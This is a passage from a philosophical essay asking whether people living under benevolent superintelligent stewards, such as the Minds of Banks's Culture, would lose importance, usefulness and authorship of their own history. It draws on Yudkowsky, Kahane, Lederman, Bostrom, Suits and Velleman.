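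The calculation also assumes that the Minds have valuable lives of their own. Yudkowsky wanted the first superintelligence to have no experiences, if possible, partly because nobody can undo the creation of a new kind of sentient being. Many philosophers hold that only sentient beings, or things that depend on them, have value in themselves. On that view, if a machine without experiences ran everything, people and animals would still be all that ultimately mattered, and the machine would be important only for what it did to them. The story would in a real sense be about people, but they would matter as a patient does in an operating theatre, where the patient is the most important person without having done anything to be proud of. That may be why Kahane, in *Importance, Fame, And Death*, argues that importance can be a genuine good for a person when it involves a positive impact and reflects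 the person's own agency.

A steward could not restore this sort of importance by giving people spectacular powers. Kahane imagines a device that lets us change the orbits of lifeless planets in distant galaxies. We would be proud of this vast power at first, but then we would notice that it made no difference where the planets went. By the same reasoning, he writes, the mayor of New York City is more important than the governor of Alaska, who governs far more land.

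### Better minds in other galaxies

In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky already believes in a "Big World" with far greater minds elsewhere in it. If importance is a share of all value, those minds should already have reduced humanity's importance to almost nothing. If the total value is infinite, any finite contribution is a zero share of it, and new Minds nearby cannot lower that share further. Kahane agrees that numerous other civilisations would massively dilute our significance, and says that it would be worse if their achievements made ours look feeble. He regards their existence as an open question, since nobody has found evidence of life elsewhere. Yudkowsky thinks the dilution has already happened, and he doesn't seem to mind it.

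Yudkowsky therefore can't be mourning a loss of importance on the largest scale. He objects to superintelligences on people's own "playing field", so perhaps he means people's importance within a smaller domain, such as the Earth, and Kahane's definition allows for that. But Kahane also insists that location doesn't matter in itself, because a pain is equally bad anywhere in the universe. So something other than distance must explain why a nearby Mind is worse than a remote one.

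The most likely explanation is that a nearby Mind can do what people would otherwise have done. A country doctor loses nothing when a better doctor practises on another continent, but most of her patients will leave if the better doctor moves in across the street and treats everyone for free. Kahane allows the difference a thing makes to be measured either by the value it actually brings about or by the value that would have been missing without it. When the country doctor cures a patient who stayed with her, she makes as much difference as ever by the first measure but none by the second, because her neighbour would have cured him anyway. Her real complaint is that nobody needs her, rather than that somebody is better at medicine.

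### Fleming and the alien

In his 2025 essay *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman asks what people would lose if machines did all their work better than they could. He grew up thinking of discovery as one of life's great prizes, but discoveries can run out, because only one person can be the first to see a territory. Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole in January 1912, a month after Roald Amundsen, and wrote that he had got there "without the reward of priority". Lederman fears that machines may leave mathematicians and philosophers in Scott's position.

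Lederman then argues that discoveries matter for what they bring about, such as the discoverer's joy, the understanding itself or the solution to a practical problem, rather than for being first. Alexander Fleming saved thousands of lives, perhaps millions, by discovering penicillin. If we learned that an alien had discovered it thousands of years earlier, we would not think that Fleming's life had been any worse, because he relieved great suffering among humans and the alien did not.

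Kahane takes a different view of a similar case. He writes that a philosopher's "footnote to a footnote to Plato" means more if humanity's reflections aren't repeating those of thousands of other civilisations. Both can be right, because Kahane is describing how important a contribution is, and Lederman is describing how well a life goes. Their examples also differ, since penicillin cures infections no matter who found it first, whereas much of a philosophical argument's interest may lie in its being new.

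But the alien in Lederman's example never comes to Earth. If it had landed in London in 1927 with enough penicillin for every hospital, Fleming would have had no one to save, and his life might well have been worse, even though the alien would have been no cleverer. The example therefore supports Yudkowsky's view that greater minds are acceptable elsewhere, but it does little to answer his objection to having them on our own playing field.

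Lederman also gives the case of William Shanks, who by 1873 had calculated pi to 707 digits by hand. He made a mistake at the 527th, so almost 200 of the digits were wrong. Shanks later spent years on a table of the reciprocals of the primes up to 110,000, calculating in the mornings and checking in the afternoons. By the 1940s a machine could have produced the table in a day. Lederman understandably feels sorry for Shanks. Yet anyone who used the table in the meantime had it decades before a machine could have produced it, and later machines don't change that. They change the situation only for someone thinking of starting such a table now.

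When Lederman wrote, some mathematicians expected to be in roughly that position. He quotes the 2018 Fields Medallist Akshay Venkatesh's prediction that the mechanisation of thought "will alter our understanding of what mathematics is". Terence Tao, another Fields Medallist, imagined machines proving thousands of theorems at once. Lederman reads Venkatesh as suggesting that mathematics might become less about getting answers and more about human understanding. A person can gain something from understanding a proof long after somebody else has found it. Lederman accepts this but finds little comfort in it, because he was trained to produce knowledge and not just to acquire it.

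### The composer and the climbers

In Banks's *Look to Windward* (2000), a composer named Ziller puts the same worry to a Mind. Ziller belongs to the Chelgrian species and lives on the Orbital Masaq'. The Mind that runs the Orbital has commissioned him to write a piece commemorating the destruction of two stars in the Idiran War, as Classic SF with Andy Johnson explains. In a passage transcribed by readers on Goodreads' *Look to Windward Quotes*, Ziller asks the Mind's avatar, the body through which it talks to people, what the point is of him or anyone else writing a symphony. He admits that the thought of Minds creating original works troubles him, at least when they are the sort he creates himself.

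The avatar first points to the composer's sense of achievement. Ziller tells it to set feelings aside and consider the listeners. The avatar says they would know that one of their own species had written the music. Ziller asks it to suppose that the listeners hadn't been told about the AI, or didn't care. The avatar replies that if they hadn't been told, someone is concealing information and the comparison is incomplete, and that it has never met a group of humans who didn't care.

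The avatar then tells Ziller to think like a mountain climber. Some people spend days struggling up a mountain, risking injury or death, only to find that others have flown to the top and are having a picnic. Ziller says he would be annoyed. The avatar agrees that landing there is considered rather rude, and says the visitors ought to share their food and show respect for the climb. But the climbers could have flown up themselves if they had only wanted the view. They wanted the struggle, which they would have missed by flying and which they still had even though others flew.

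This is a good answer for climbers, but it depends on the goal being something they could have had by easier means. If a climber were carrying medicine to an injured party and the aircraft had delivered it an hour earlier, he would be glad for the patients, but he could hardly say that the climb itself had been his purpose. Music lies between these cases. Ziller wants to write it, but he also wants it to do something for an audience, and the Mind could do that part without him. The Mind's choice to commission him suggests that a symphony by a Chelgrian differs from an equally good one by a Mind, much as a letter from a friend differs from a better one by a stranger. The answer holds for music only as long as listeners care who wrote the piece.

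Banks thought the Culture's people had settled this question for themselves. In an interview with Strange Horizons, he said that creativity was very important in the Culture, but only at an amateur level. People make things because they enjoy it and find it fulfilling, not to prove how brilliant they are, because they know at the back of their minds that almost any Mind could do it better. That sounds healthy, though it describes a society without anyone like Ziller, who is a foreigner there.

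### Chess after the machines

We have some evidence about how people behave when machines overtake them. Lederman notes that chess has never been more popular, even though Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's chess computer Deep Blue in 1997. He adds that the Greeks ran races at Olympia long after they had domesticated the horse. As a counterexample, he mentions Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to a Google program in 2016 and later retired. Lee explained that even if he became the number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated".

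Jason Polak, a reader who replied to Lederman, doubted that computers had left chess unharmed. He argued that the world championship has become less interesting because computers have turned so much of the game into technical preparation, and that players have taken up a variant in which the pieces start in random positions. He also thought the comparison with sport was flawed, because people watch a high jump to see a human body do it, but they want the finished product from art or thought. Lederman answered that people may be able to change what they value in such things.

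Popularity is a crude measure that doesn't show whether the best players have lost something ordinary players never had. Chess is also an easy case. Kahane recalls that the philosopher Robert Nozick used it as an example of something that has value but isn't important, because it has little impact on anything else. Even if chess survives the arrival of superior players, that doesn't show that medicine, science or government would.

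Chess also bars engines from the world championship and treats consulting one during a game as cheating, so the champion is still a human. Yudkowsky asks for something similar when he says that superintelligences should stay off the local playing field. Chess players can exclude engines because no one suffers when the weaker player makes the move, whereas in a hospital someone usually does suffer if the less capable party decides.

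### Superiors whom nobody notices

If people mind only the feeling of inferiority, a tactful steward could remove the problem by keeping out of sight. In the online novella *Friendship Is Optimal*, a superintelligence called CelestAI has instructions to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". It moves human minds into a virtual world based on the cartoon *My Little Pony* and creates companions for them who are full persons themselves. People busy with these friends have little reason to think about how far CelestAI surpasses them all. A reader of *Amputation of Destiny* similarly proposed creating people who care little about status, so that everyone else can be impressive in their own community. Superintelligences would also run adventures in which each person becomes a hero to companions who genuinely admire them.

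If the feeling of being outclassed were the only harm, a steward could remove it by hiding so well that nobody ever suspected it existed. But the destiny objection cannot rest on that feeling, because it concerns a future in which every life goes well, and a life of humiliation does not. Yudkowsky himself blurs the distinction between feeling outclassed and losing something when he suggests giving new people an emotional makeup that would stop them from feeling overshadowed. That would help with the feeling, but if people beside greater minds have really lost something, it would only stop them from noticing the loss.

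Kahane argues that importance doesn't depend on what anyone knows. If Brod had burned Kafka's manuscripts, he says, Kafka would still have been an important literary figure, though nobody would have known it. By the same reasoning, people who believe they are the most important beings around may be wrong, and hiding the Minds from them would leave humanity's share of importance just as small.

Whether a hidden superintelligence harms people, though, depends on what it does, not on its superiority alone. If it sat at the bottom of the ocean, thinking about mathematics and never affecting anyone, human importance on Earth would be much lower by Kahane's measure, but few people would say that a sculptor in Lisbon had lost anything. If it instead arranged her career, sending buyers to her exhibitions and discouraging her rivals, she would lose a good deal. Concealment would make the loss worse,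 because her success would no longer be the achievement she took it for. A child who learns that her father let her win at chess is upset for the same reason, not because she has discovered that he plays better.

### The charge of envy

Yudkowsky's imaginary critics blame his complaint on a "small and mean" soul. Lederman's version is sharper and aimed partly at himself. He writes that it would be a strange kind of narcissism to lament the end of other people's suffering and disease because it deprives you of the chance to be a hero.

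Yudkowsky's Big World reply doesn't refute the charge of envy, because people usually envy those near them. They envy a colleague's promotion but give no thought to a stranger's on the other side of the world. Someone who tolerated superior minds only at a great distance would be behaving as an envious person does.

Kahane considers a similar accusation, that anyone who wants to be important on a cosmic scale is a narcissist. He concedes that wanting cosmic celebrity is somewhat embarrassing. But most people only want not to be insignificant, which he finds hard to criticise. He adds that a bad motive for wanting something doesn't show that the thing is unimportant. Fantasising about being a hero may be childish, for example, but heroes still exist.

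Those replies defend people who want to matter, but they don't show that a smaller share is a loss. If Shakespeare had died early, Jonson would have been far more important, but the world would have had fewer great plays. Jonson had no good reason to wish for that, and he wrote one of the most famous tributes to Shakespeare. A share grows when the total shrinks, so anyone who cares about their share for its own sake has a reason to want less of value in the world. This is a strong objection to treating comparative importance as what people lose to the Minds. If the Minds' lives and works are good, they add to what is worth caring about, and humanity's smaller share of a much better whole is no more a misfortune than Jonson's was.

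Someone who objects to the Culture's Minds can test whether she is motivated by envy by imagining a Mind that lives next door, composes better music than anyone has ever heard, and leaves all the work and decisions to humans. If she still wants it gone, the charge of envy is probably fair. If she would gladly visit to hear the music, something other than the Minds' superior ability troubles her about the Culture. Yudkowsky's wish for "no higher beings above us" is ambiguous, since a being can be above us in ability or in authority.

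One of Lederman's fears passes this test, although it still concerns greater ability. He feels part of large human projects, such as the advancement of knowledge, even though he calls his own field a backwater and can't follow every detail of what the leading figures do. He understands enough to share in the effort. Like the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter, he fears that even a gentle superintelligence would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches, so nobody could feel part of its projects. A minor player on a team can be happy that others are better, so the fear of no longer understanding what they are doing is different from envy.

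How much less human action would matter depends on the Minds and on how much of their work they could explain. The Mind of Masaq' tells Ziller, in words he understands, about people it killed in the war and how disgusting it found the killing. It also tells him that he has perhaps twenty or thirty separate thoughts in a second, while it has billions.

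## Whether people need to be needed

In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky extends the country doctor's complaint to everyone in the Culture. He writes that the Minds don't need the humans, "and yet the humans need to be needed". This complaint need not come from envy, since the doctor might feel just as idle if people stopped falling ill.

### The dilemma about Contact

Banks's answer was Contact, whose good works abroad were supposed to be the only justification for the easy life at home. Yudkowsky thinks this leaves the Culture in an unstable moral position. If its people's lives are worth having for their own sake, they need no further justification, and if they aren't, somebody ought to change them. Good works can't supply the missing justification, because the Minds could do the same work better and faster. The rescue work would also end, since the aim is to rescue everyone as quickly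 as possible, and anyone who had lived only for that would have nothing left to live for.

The dilemma refutes Banks's claim that good works are the *only* justification, but it doesn't remove the wish to be useful. A doctor with a happy marriage and a good garden doesn't need medicine to justify her existence, yet she may badly want to be of use. If she can't be, she may feel the lack, and her life can be missing something even though it is well worth living.

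The other half of the dilemma assumes that the Minds are better at everything Contact does. One reader of the essay objected that, in the novels, there are always a few humans who can make the right decision every time, and that the Culture greatly respects them. But that doesn't help the rest of the thirty trillion people. The vicarious usefulness that Banks describes doesn't help them either, because a citizen who never leaves her Orbital could be just as proud of the good her society does if every member of Contact were a Mind.

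A kind steward might respond by finding people something to do. Yudkowsky says that "cute little roles" won't work if any Mind could perform them better in a flash and they exist only to supply meaning. He doesn't explain this at length, but such roles seem to be circular. A worker is normally satisfied because she has done something that somebody wanted done, but in these roles her satisfaction is the whole purpose of the job. If a hospital lets a lonely retired man deliver meals that a machine could deliver faster, it is looking after him, and he may feel differently about the meals once he realises this. Giving him more important work would make the problem worse, because patients would then receive poorer care in order to give him a sense of purpose.

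### Widgets and gadgets

Another reply to Yudkowsky is that superior machines would still have a use for people. Even if one country produces everything more efficiently than another, both can gain if the weaker country concentrates on a few goods and trades them. The reader who made this argument credited Adam Smith with the idea, though economists usually credit David Ricardo. To show when trade stops benefiting both sides, a second reader gave an example in which a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, while a human can make one widget or one gadget.

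Each time the Mind makes a widget, it gives up two gadgets it could have made in the same time, while the human gives up only one. Economists would therefore say that the human has a comparative advantage in widgets, even though he makes them a thousand times more slowly. Suppose the Mind divides its year equally and makes 500 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. If the human makes one widget, the Mind can make 499 and use the time saved to make two more gadgets, so together they have 500 widgets and 1,002 gadgets. If the human made a gadget instead, they would have the same 500 widgets but only 1,001 gadgets.

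Both can gain from the trade. If the human trades his widget for one and a half gadgets, he gets more than the one gadget he could have made instead, and the Mind gives up less than the two gadgets it would have lost by making the widget itself.

All this depends on Minds being scarce. If another Mind is always available, no Mind has to stop making gadgets to make a widget. The second reader pointed out that the matter in humans could be used to build Minds instead. Two Minds can make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets a year, whereas a Mind and a human can make only 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. On these figures, employing a human is efficient only if he uses less than a thousandth of the resources a Mind uses.

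A benevolent steward wouldn't turn anyone into spare parts, which slightly helps the argument. The steward would feed and house people whether they worked or not, so their upkeep isn't part of the cost of a widget, and human work is a gain again. But a year of that work saves the Mind only a thousandth of a year, or just under nine hours. If the Mind spends longer than that supplying the person with materials and checking his work, it would do better to leave him alone. If Minds were a billion times faster than people, a year of human labour would save about three hundredths of a second. Trade might keep people slightly useful under a steward, but little would be lost if they stopped working.

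### Two kinds of redundancy

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) sets aside even this slight usefulness and imagines a "post-instrumental" condition, in which no practical purpose requires human effort. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy from deep redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines do virtually all the jobs, but people still have reasons to do things for themselves. For example, they have to exercise to get fit and study to learn Portuguese. In deep redundancy those reasons disappear too, because tiny robots condition people's muscles while they sleep and an AI edits new knowledge and skills directly into their brains.

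Bostrom considers shallow redundancy relatively easy to live with. He recommends a culture of leisure that teaches people to enjoy hobbies, nature, conversation and the arts. Deep redundancy is harder to live with because it takes away even people's practical reasons for improving themselves. A steward could decide every war and treaty without making people deeply redundant. Like Yudkowsky's good teacher, it could also refuse to hand out knowledge that people can acquire by studying, which would leave them at least that work to do.

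Some philosophers would say that a deeply redundant life lacks meaning. According to Hammerton, Thaddeus Metz's theory requires a meaningful life to be directed towards the good in a way that produces value, which would be impossible if all human effort were redundant. Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates the good things around her. That might be enough for some kinds of meaning, but a person who loves her patients and can do nothing for them is unlikely to accept appreciation as a substitute for helping. Hammerton complains that Bostrom never works out how to weigh such a loss against the pleasures and beauty of his utopia.

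### Needing a result and needing a person

A woman whose father has died may need somebody to arrange the funeral. Any good undertaker can do this, and she doesn't much mind who does as long as it gets done. She may also need her brother to be there, and somebody more capable would be no substitute, because she wants him in particular.

A steward can take over nearly all of the first kind of need, but it can't take over the second in the same way, because being someone's brother isn't a skill. In an interview, Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom explains how this leaves people with real purposes even in a solved world. Suppose Anna cares about Ben and wants him to have what he wants, and Ben wants Anna herself to do something. She can't delegate it to a machine, because then Ben wouldn't get what he wanted. The host, Spencer Greenberg, gives the example of a friend who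 asks you to give a wedding speech. If you read out something an AI wrote with no effort from you, your friend may be disappointed even if the speech is excellent. Bostrom thinks traditions can work the same way, since a community that built robots to perform its rituals would not have kept its tradition going.

These purposes can be contrived. *Book Review*, an article about *Deep Utopia* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a scheme in which one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest. The climber can then save someone from sadness, and the person who made the pledge gets the satisfaction of giving somebody a purpose. The reviewer calls such solutions a little gimmicky and prefers the example of a grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her, since only they can grant that request.

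The pledge and the grandmother's request differ in the same way as the retired man's meal round and an ordinary job. The person who made the pledge wants the climb only because the climber needs a purpose, whereas the grandmother would have wanted to be remembered even if her descendants had been busy. Yudkowsky is right about roles that somebody invents to make people feel needed, but his objection doesn't apply when a bride wants her oldest friend to speak.

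Family life mixes the two kinds of need. A child with a fever needs medicine, which a machine could provide, but she also wants her father. Lederman reports Bostrom's uncomfortable conclusion that if a robot could raise your child with more skill and endless patience, it would be selfish to get in the way. Lederman is unsure. He points out that much of care deals with small needs, and that the value of helping each other might outweigh our doing it less well than a robot. That seems right about bedtime stories, but it would be a poor reason to keep a robot surgeon away from a child with a burst appendix.

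A steward could still weaken the second kind of need by supplying better company. Greenberg says a friend told him she still preferred to discuss her problems with him rather than with an AI, but that this wasn't true of all her friends, which he found a little scary. Bostrom allows that AI companions might remove one of the practical ways people help each other. He adds that the dislike of such companions may be a hang-up of people who grew up without them. Even if younger people don't share that dislike, someone whose friends stop calling has lost something. But the AI companions would cause that loss, and a steward could run all of public life without offering anyone a companion.

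### Games

People who have no practical work left could also set themselves difficult goals. The Canadian philosopher Bernard Suits made the classic case for this in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue about a utopia where machines build a house for anyone who wants one and thinks of it. Suits argues that since nobody there needs to do anything as a means to something else, playing games is the only thing still worth doing.

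Suits defines a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His longer definition has four parts. A game has a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. It has permitted means of reaching that goal, and rules that forbid more efficient means, such as carrying the ball there by hand. The players accept the rules just because doing so makes the activity possible. Lederman prefers to call these activities artificial projects, because the definition also covers things like Scott's and Amundsen's expeditions to the South Pole.

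Games give people something to strive for, and a superior machine can't spoil them because the rules forbid its help. *Book Review* questions even this, on the grounds that weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could predict exactly how much each person would lift after each year of the best possible regimen, the contest would come down to who missed the fewest sessions. But this is an objection to perfect prediction rather than to stewards, who could withhold their forecasts.

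Jason Polak, the reader who doubted that computers had left chess unharmed, also objected more broadly that only a sheltered academic could think most people would find real meaning in games. Lederman replied that academics may be worse than others at finding it there, because they love their jobs and expect so much from them. The lives of many retired people support Lederman's view, though most of them worked before they retired.

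Games do less to meet the need to be needed. A golfer has a goal, but nobody depends on him to reach it. A goalkeeper's team does depend on him during the match, because it can't replace him with a machine. How much this matters outside the game depends on how much his team and its supporters care about winning, and Bostrom's Ben may care a great deal.

Suits himself doubted that games would be enough. One inhabitant of his utopia, John Striver, wants to work, and his boredom helps bring it down. Research Outreach's *Envisioning Utopia* (2020), an article on the work of the Suits scholar Deborah Vossen, says that Suits leaves the reader with a choice between delusion and oblivion. People can pretend that their efforts are still necessary, or they can decide that a life of play isn't worth living. Vossen looks for a way out in being "in the zone", when a player is fully absorbed in a game.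 Absorption may well cure boredom, but it can only help people who want to be useful forget that they aren't.

### Danaher, Lederman and the end of service

Much of the gloom about redundancy comes from people with pleasant jobs. Lederman quotes the Irish lawyer and philosopher John Danaher, who argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that work "is bad for most people most of the time" and that we should hasten human obsolescence in it. Danaher defines work as using a skill for economic reward, and says its faults include rigid hierarchies and a lack of control over one's time. He accepts that jobs also let people excel at something, contribute to society, belong to a community and gain status, but he thinks hobbies and volunteering could provide all of these if people didn't have to spend their days earning a living.

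Three of these goods seem fairly safe under a steward. An amateur choir, for example, can offer excellence, company and some recognition. Contributing to society is harder, because a volunteer needs somebody to help, and a soup kitchen has nobody to serve if the Minds have already fed everyone. Danaher's argument therefore gives stronger support to the claim that people don't need jobs than to the claim that they don't need to be useful. He also worries that AI could cut people off from much of the meaning they find in moral and intellectual activity.

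Lederman defines service as work that meets other people's significant needs and wants. He thinks it is clearly good in itself, and that it makes the life of the person who does it go better, whether she is a nurse or a banker. If every need has been met, that good is gone, and Lederman says that everyone should count its absence as a loss. He finds an early statement of this worry in *R.U.R.*, Karel Čapek's 1920 play about robots, where the manager promises a world without toil and an engineer replies that there was "something good in service".

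But Lederman expects that love, friendship and new works of art could more than compensate for the end of needed work. He reminds pessimists how bad most work is, and tells the story of Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan who couldn't find a job that left him any time for himself. Luo cycled to Tibet and back, took up reading philosophy, and in 2021 published a post called "Lying Flat is Justice", in which many overworked young Chinese people recognised their own situation.

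Lederman compares his own feelings to those of his wife's parents, who live in an Alpine valley in Italy where the local dialects are dying. These dialects have separate words for boiled and dried chestnuts, and every hundred yards of the path to the summer pastures has its own name. Young people now drive up too fast to use the names, and some buy their chestnuts in a shop. The old people grieve for this, but they don't want to go back fifty years, when they couldn't be sure of a meal. Lederman thinks it would likewise be reasonable to grieve for the loss of needed work in a world that was much better overall.

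The comparison works well for grief, but it doesn't settle whether service is good in itself. If service is valuable only because needs are bad and service removes them, then a world without needs would be no more deficient than a town where nothing ever burns down, and the firemen would have no cause for regret. But people often value helping each other even when little is at stake. If a man has made his wife's coffee every morning for forty years, both of them may be sorry when a machine starts doing it better.

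If serving others is valuable in itself, that value must be fairly limited where the needs are serious, since nobody should want to keep cancer so that oncologists stay useful. How much the loss of chances to serve should count against the good a steward does is a question about value in general.

### Meaning that people cannot simply replace

Lederman compares a world where people's work is needed with one where it isn't, and concludes that the second could be better. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, considers the people who have to move from the first to the second. He responds to writers, including Danaher, who say that losing work is no great threat to meaning because people can find meaning elsewhere, often in something better. Scripter accepts that they can in principle, but denies that this makes up for what a particular displaced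 worker loses.

Scripter gives two reasons. The first is that meaning is embedded in a society. Where most adults have jobs and respect each other for having them, someone without a job may see himself as a failure, whatever hobbies he takes up. The second is that meaning is "thick", in that people build it up over their lives. Scripter draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who called the undertakings that give people a reason to go on living "ground projects". A person can't adopt a new one at will. If self-driving lorries replaced long-distance drivers almost overnight, a man who had always thought of himself as a trucker might agree that music is a wonderful source of meaning and still get nothing out of it. Scripter calls this the accessibility problem.

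He also distinguishes two ways of losing meaning. A "meaning whack" is the sudden loss of a source of meaning, and a "meaning wipe" is the loss of a whole kind of source, such as a skill or an occupation. The trucker suffers both, since his job goes quickly and he can't get another one like it. A basic income would replace his wages but wouldn't restore his sense of who he is.

Scripter quotes Lederman in support, and their views are closer than they first appear, because a world can be much better overall even if some of the people who lived through the change never recovered from it. Lederman suspects that he would be one of them. Few of us would tell a widow that another man could replace her husband, and both are surely right to reject the similar view that people can move meaning from one activity to another without loss.

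But Scripter's argument gives the destiny objection little support. He limits it to a transition period in which machines have taken many jobs but society still revolves around work, and he grants that later generations who have never known work may have nothing to lament. The Culture has existed for thousands of years, and nobody in it misses a lost career. A benevolent steward could also prevent much of the harm by acting slowly, for example by letting current truckers drive until they retire. Scripter's argument also concerns workers whose lives get worse because they lose their meaning, whereas the objection concerns futures in which every life goes well. Lederman's claim about service is more relevant, because if service is good in itself, people born in the Culture lack that good even if they never miss it.

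### Usefulness without the Minds

That would be a real loss, but removing the Minds wouldn't fix it. People in Yudkowsky's future without Minds are just as rich and healthy as people in the Culture, so they have no more patients to treat. Wanting to be a useful doctor is therefore no reason to prefer that future. People could also be very useful and still have the other complaint, that they don't direct their own future. A steward might leave all the nursing, teaching and cooking to them while deciding for itself which wars to fight.

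In the future without Minds, people are still needed to make decisions. *Book Review* notes that Bostrom barely discusses politics, although even a solved world would have open questions, such as whether to permit zones where no machine will rescue a climber who falls into a crevasse, and what to do if she changes her mind and calls for help. A Mind could predict the consequences of each rule better than any assembly. It could also choose the rule, but then the climbers would live under someone else's decision. Yudkowsky ends his complaint about Contact by saying that people need "a destiny to make for themselves", which is much more than something useful to do.

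## Humanity as the author of its own history

Humanity is the author of its history to the extent that human choices explain the course history takes. A nurse on an Orbital could save lives every day and still have no part in this authorship, because she has no say in whether her civilisation goes to war. A retired farmer who votes on the war has a small part, even if nobody much needs him. In a passenger future, human choices explain very little of history's course. If the steward chooses well, the loss can't lie in the results, so it would have to resemble what a person loses when somebody else runs her life well.

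### Earned success and windfalls

J. David Velleman argues in "Well-Being and Time" (1991) that how good a life is for the person living it doesn't depend only on how well off she is at each moment. He imagines two lives with equal amounts of well-being. One starts with a deprived childhood and years of setbacks and ends with success and a peaceful retirement. The other starts with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then slides into disaster and a miserable old age. He thinks most people would consider the first life better, and not only as a story.

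Velleman concludes that events get part of their meaning from what comes before and after them, and that this meaning affects how good the whole life is. Philosophers call this narrative value. Velleman suspects that a politician choosing between ten successful years in his thirties and ten in his fifties would be indifferent if he knew only the timing. He would care if he learned that the early success would end in a sudden fall, whereas the late one would complete a long rise. It also matters how success comes about. After years of fruitless campaigning, the politician might win an election, or he might win the lottery and retire. The election would reward his efforts, whereas the lottery would make them unnecessary, even if both left him equally well off from then on.

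A benevolent steward could make people's past efforts a waste in the same way. British women campaigned for decades before some of them won the vote in 1918. Suppose a steward had taken over in 1919, abolished elections and enacted everything these women would have voted for. Their daily lives might have improved, but the campaign would have lost much of its point.

Some philosophers deny that narrative value exists. *A new well-being atomism*, which defends the view that Velleman rejects, holds that a life's value to the person living it depends only on the value of its moments, but gives a richer account of what can make a moment good. Perhaps the day of a hard-won election is itself better than the day of a lottery win. The National Humanities Center's *Narrative and Personal Good* (2010) finds that the narrative theory's link between stories and welfare most needs support. An event's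 place in a story may change what it means without making anyone better or worse off. If narrative value doesn't exist even in a single life, it can't explain what humanity loses, and the destiny objection needs another basis.

Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) gives stories an even larger role. To know what a man is doing when he digs his garden, we have to know whether he is taking exercise, preparing for winter or pleasing his wife, and each answer makes the digging part of a longer story. But MacIntyre thinks people are at most co-authors of their stories, because they are born into situations they didn't choose and have parts in other people's stories. This makes authorship a matter of degree. A woman can lead her own life even if it is full of accidents, and humanity can likewise be the author of its history even though plagues and droughts have shaped much of it.

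### Whether humanity has a life story

The suffragettes' campaign was part of their own lives. It is harder to say what a person loses if they are born on an Orbital thousands of years after people last governed themselves. If the loss is to humanity as a whole, then humanity must be the sort of thing that can itself be better or worse off because of how its history goes.

Velleman's example of a cow offers a way to test this. He assumes that a cow can't think of itself as lasting through time, so it can't care about the order in which good and bad things happen to it. He also thinks that nothing can be good in itself for a creature that can't care about it. It follows that a cow's life as a whole can't be good or bad for it, though individual moments can.

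Humanity seems even worse placed than the cow, since it has no mind, and nobody lives through more than a tiny part of its history. But people, unlike the cow, can mourn the victims of the Black Death and worry about the climate in 2200, so humanity's history can matter to them even if it can't matter to humanity itself.

People who do care about humanity writing its own history might still welcome a steward, because Velleman's better life ends in a peaceful retirement, and perhaps humanity has earned one. But humanity's retirement would last too long. If people have existed for 300,000 years and spend the next 30 million under a steward, they will have run their own affairs for about 1 per cent of their history. That is like a woman who lives to eighty retiring before her first birthday. Retirement also suits people whose powers are declining, whereas Yudkowsky thinks humanity has hardly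 begun to grow up.

In a comment on Lederman's essay, Yue Tu describes AI as humanity's offspring and the next central figure in life's narrative, and recommends accepting this with humility, because one species has always replaced another. Parents can take pride in children who surpass them, but most would object if their children, however brilliant and loving, took over their bank accounts and votes while the parents were still capable of managing them. The fact that species have replaced one another also doesn't make replacement good.

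### Whether humanity is an agent

Individuals can write their own histories because they can form plans and carry them out, but humanity may not be able to do this. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit explain when a group counts as an agent in its own right. It must have goals and beliefs about the world, and be able to act on those beliefs to pursue its goals. A company or a state can meet these conditions, but a crowd in a railway station can't.

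Voting on everything isn't enough to turn a crowd into an agent, because the majority's judgements can contradict each other. Suppose three blocs of countries must decide whether to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, and all agree to do it only if it is both necessary and safe. The first bloc thinks it is both, the second thinks it is necessary but unsafe, and the third thinks it is safe but unnecessary. Two blocs consider it necessary, two consider it safe, and two oppose it. A world government that followed the majority on every point would believe the plan met both conditions and still reject it. To avoid such contradictions, a group must be organised so that it settles some matters by working out what its other judgements imply, even when most members disagree with the result.

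Humanity has no organisation that does this for everyone. It has occasionally acted together, as in the campaign that eradicated smallpox and the 1987 Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer, which every country eventually ratified. But by List and Pettit's standard, humanity has written very little of its history so far. A steward would mainly take away humanity's chance to become an agent. Yudkowsky hopes for roughly that kind of agency when he imagines people eventually deciding what sort of galaxy to create. Losing the chance could be serious, but nobody knows whether humanity would ever have become organised enough to take it.

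A shared history may not need a single agent, though. English speakers made their language over many centuries, mostly without meaning to, by borrowing words and dropping endings. If an expert committee replaced English with something clearer and corrected everyone's slips, the speakers would no longer be making their language, even though no single agent would have lost control of it. The people of the Culture are in this position, since the Minds designed Marain for them.

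MacIntyre's account of tradition is a little more demanding. He describes a living tradition as an argument that continues across generations, partly about what the tradition is for. Much of human history fits this description, including the histories of science, law and religion. No one person or body directs this kind of argument, but the people in it know they are answering one another.

*Decolonization and Self-Determination* (Stilz, 2015) uses a stricter account of joint action, taken from the philosopher Christopher Kutz. People act together when each does their part because it contributes to something they are all doing together, as citizens do when they vote or pay taxes. They needn't know one another or agree with every policy, but they must be aware of contributing to a common enterprise. Speakers of English generally lack that awareness.

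Human history contains some joint projects, many long arguments, and very many choices whose effects nobody intended. If authorship requires only that human choices explain how things turn out, humanity has largely been the author of its own history. Authorship in this loose sense is less to be proud of than a life led according to plan, since it includes all the wars that nobody wanted, but a steward would end it just as surely.

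### Passengers already

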